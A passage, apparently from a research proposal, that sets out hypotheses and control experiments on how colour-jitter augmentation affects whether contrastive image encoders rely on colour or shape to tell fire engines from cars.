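| Jitter makes colour less decodable but does not change the preference | Probe scores stay the same at every strength, although colour becomes harder to decode |
| Fine-tuning relearns colour from the pixels | Probe scores rise with jitter strength, but scores after fine-tuning do not |
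| Pretraining has a lasting effect on the preference | Scores rise with jitter strength both for probes and after fine-tuning |

The first three hypotheses are alternatives, and so are the last two. The shape-bias results of Hermann and colleagues favour the second hypothesis, since SimCLR's augmentations raised shape bias at least as much in a supervised network. But the supervised encoders may score close to 1 even without jitter, because training with labels already reduces reliance on paint colour. Scores near either end of the scale leave little room for differences between encoders. If the scores were all close to −1, adding small shares of blue fire engines and red cars to the training half would help. If they were all close to 1, the added vehicles could be labelled by colour instead.

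Another set of contrastive encoders could be trained with the same jitter in both views of each image, as in the DINOv2 experiments of Moutakanni and colleagues. If jitter works by making colour unreliable for matching views, these encoders should score like encoders trained without jitter. If it works by showing the network more varied colours, they should score like encoders trained with separate jitter for each view.

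A score of 1 would not show which cue had replaced colour, because a fire engine also differs from a car in its texture and in parts such as the ladder. Testing the network on the same vehicles rendered with swapped textures, or without the ladder, would narrow down the possible cues.
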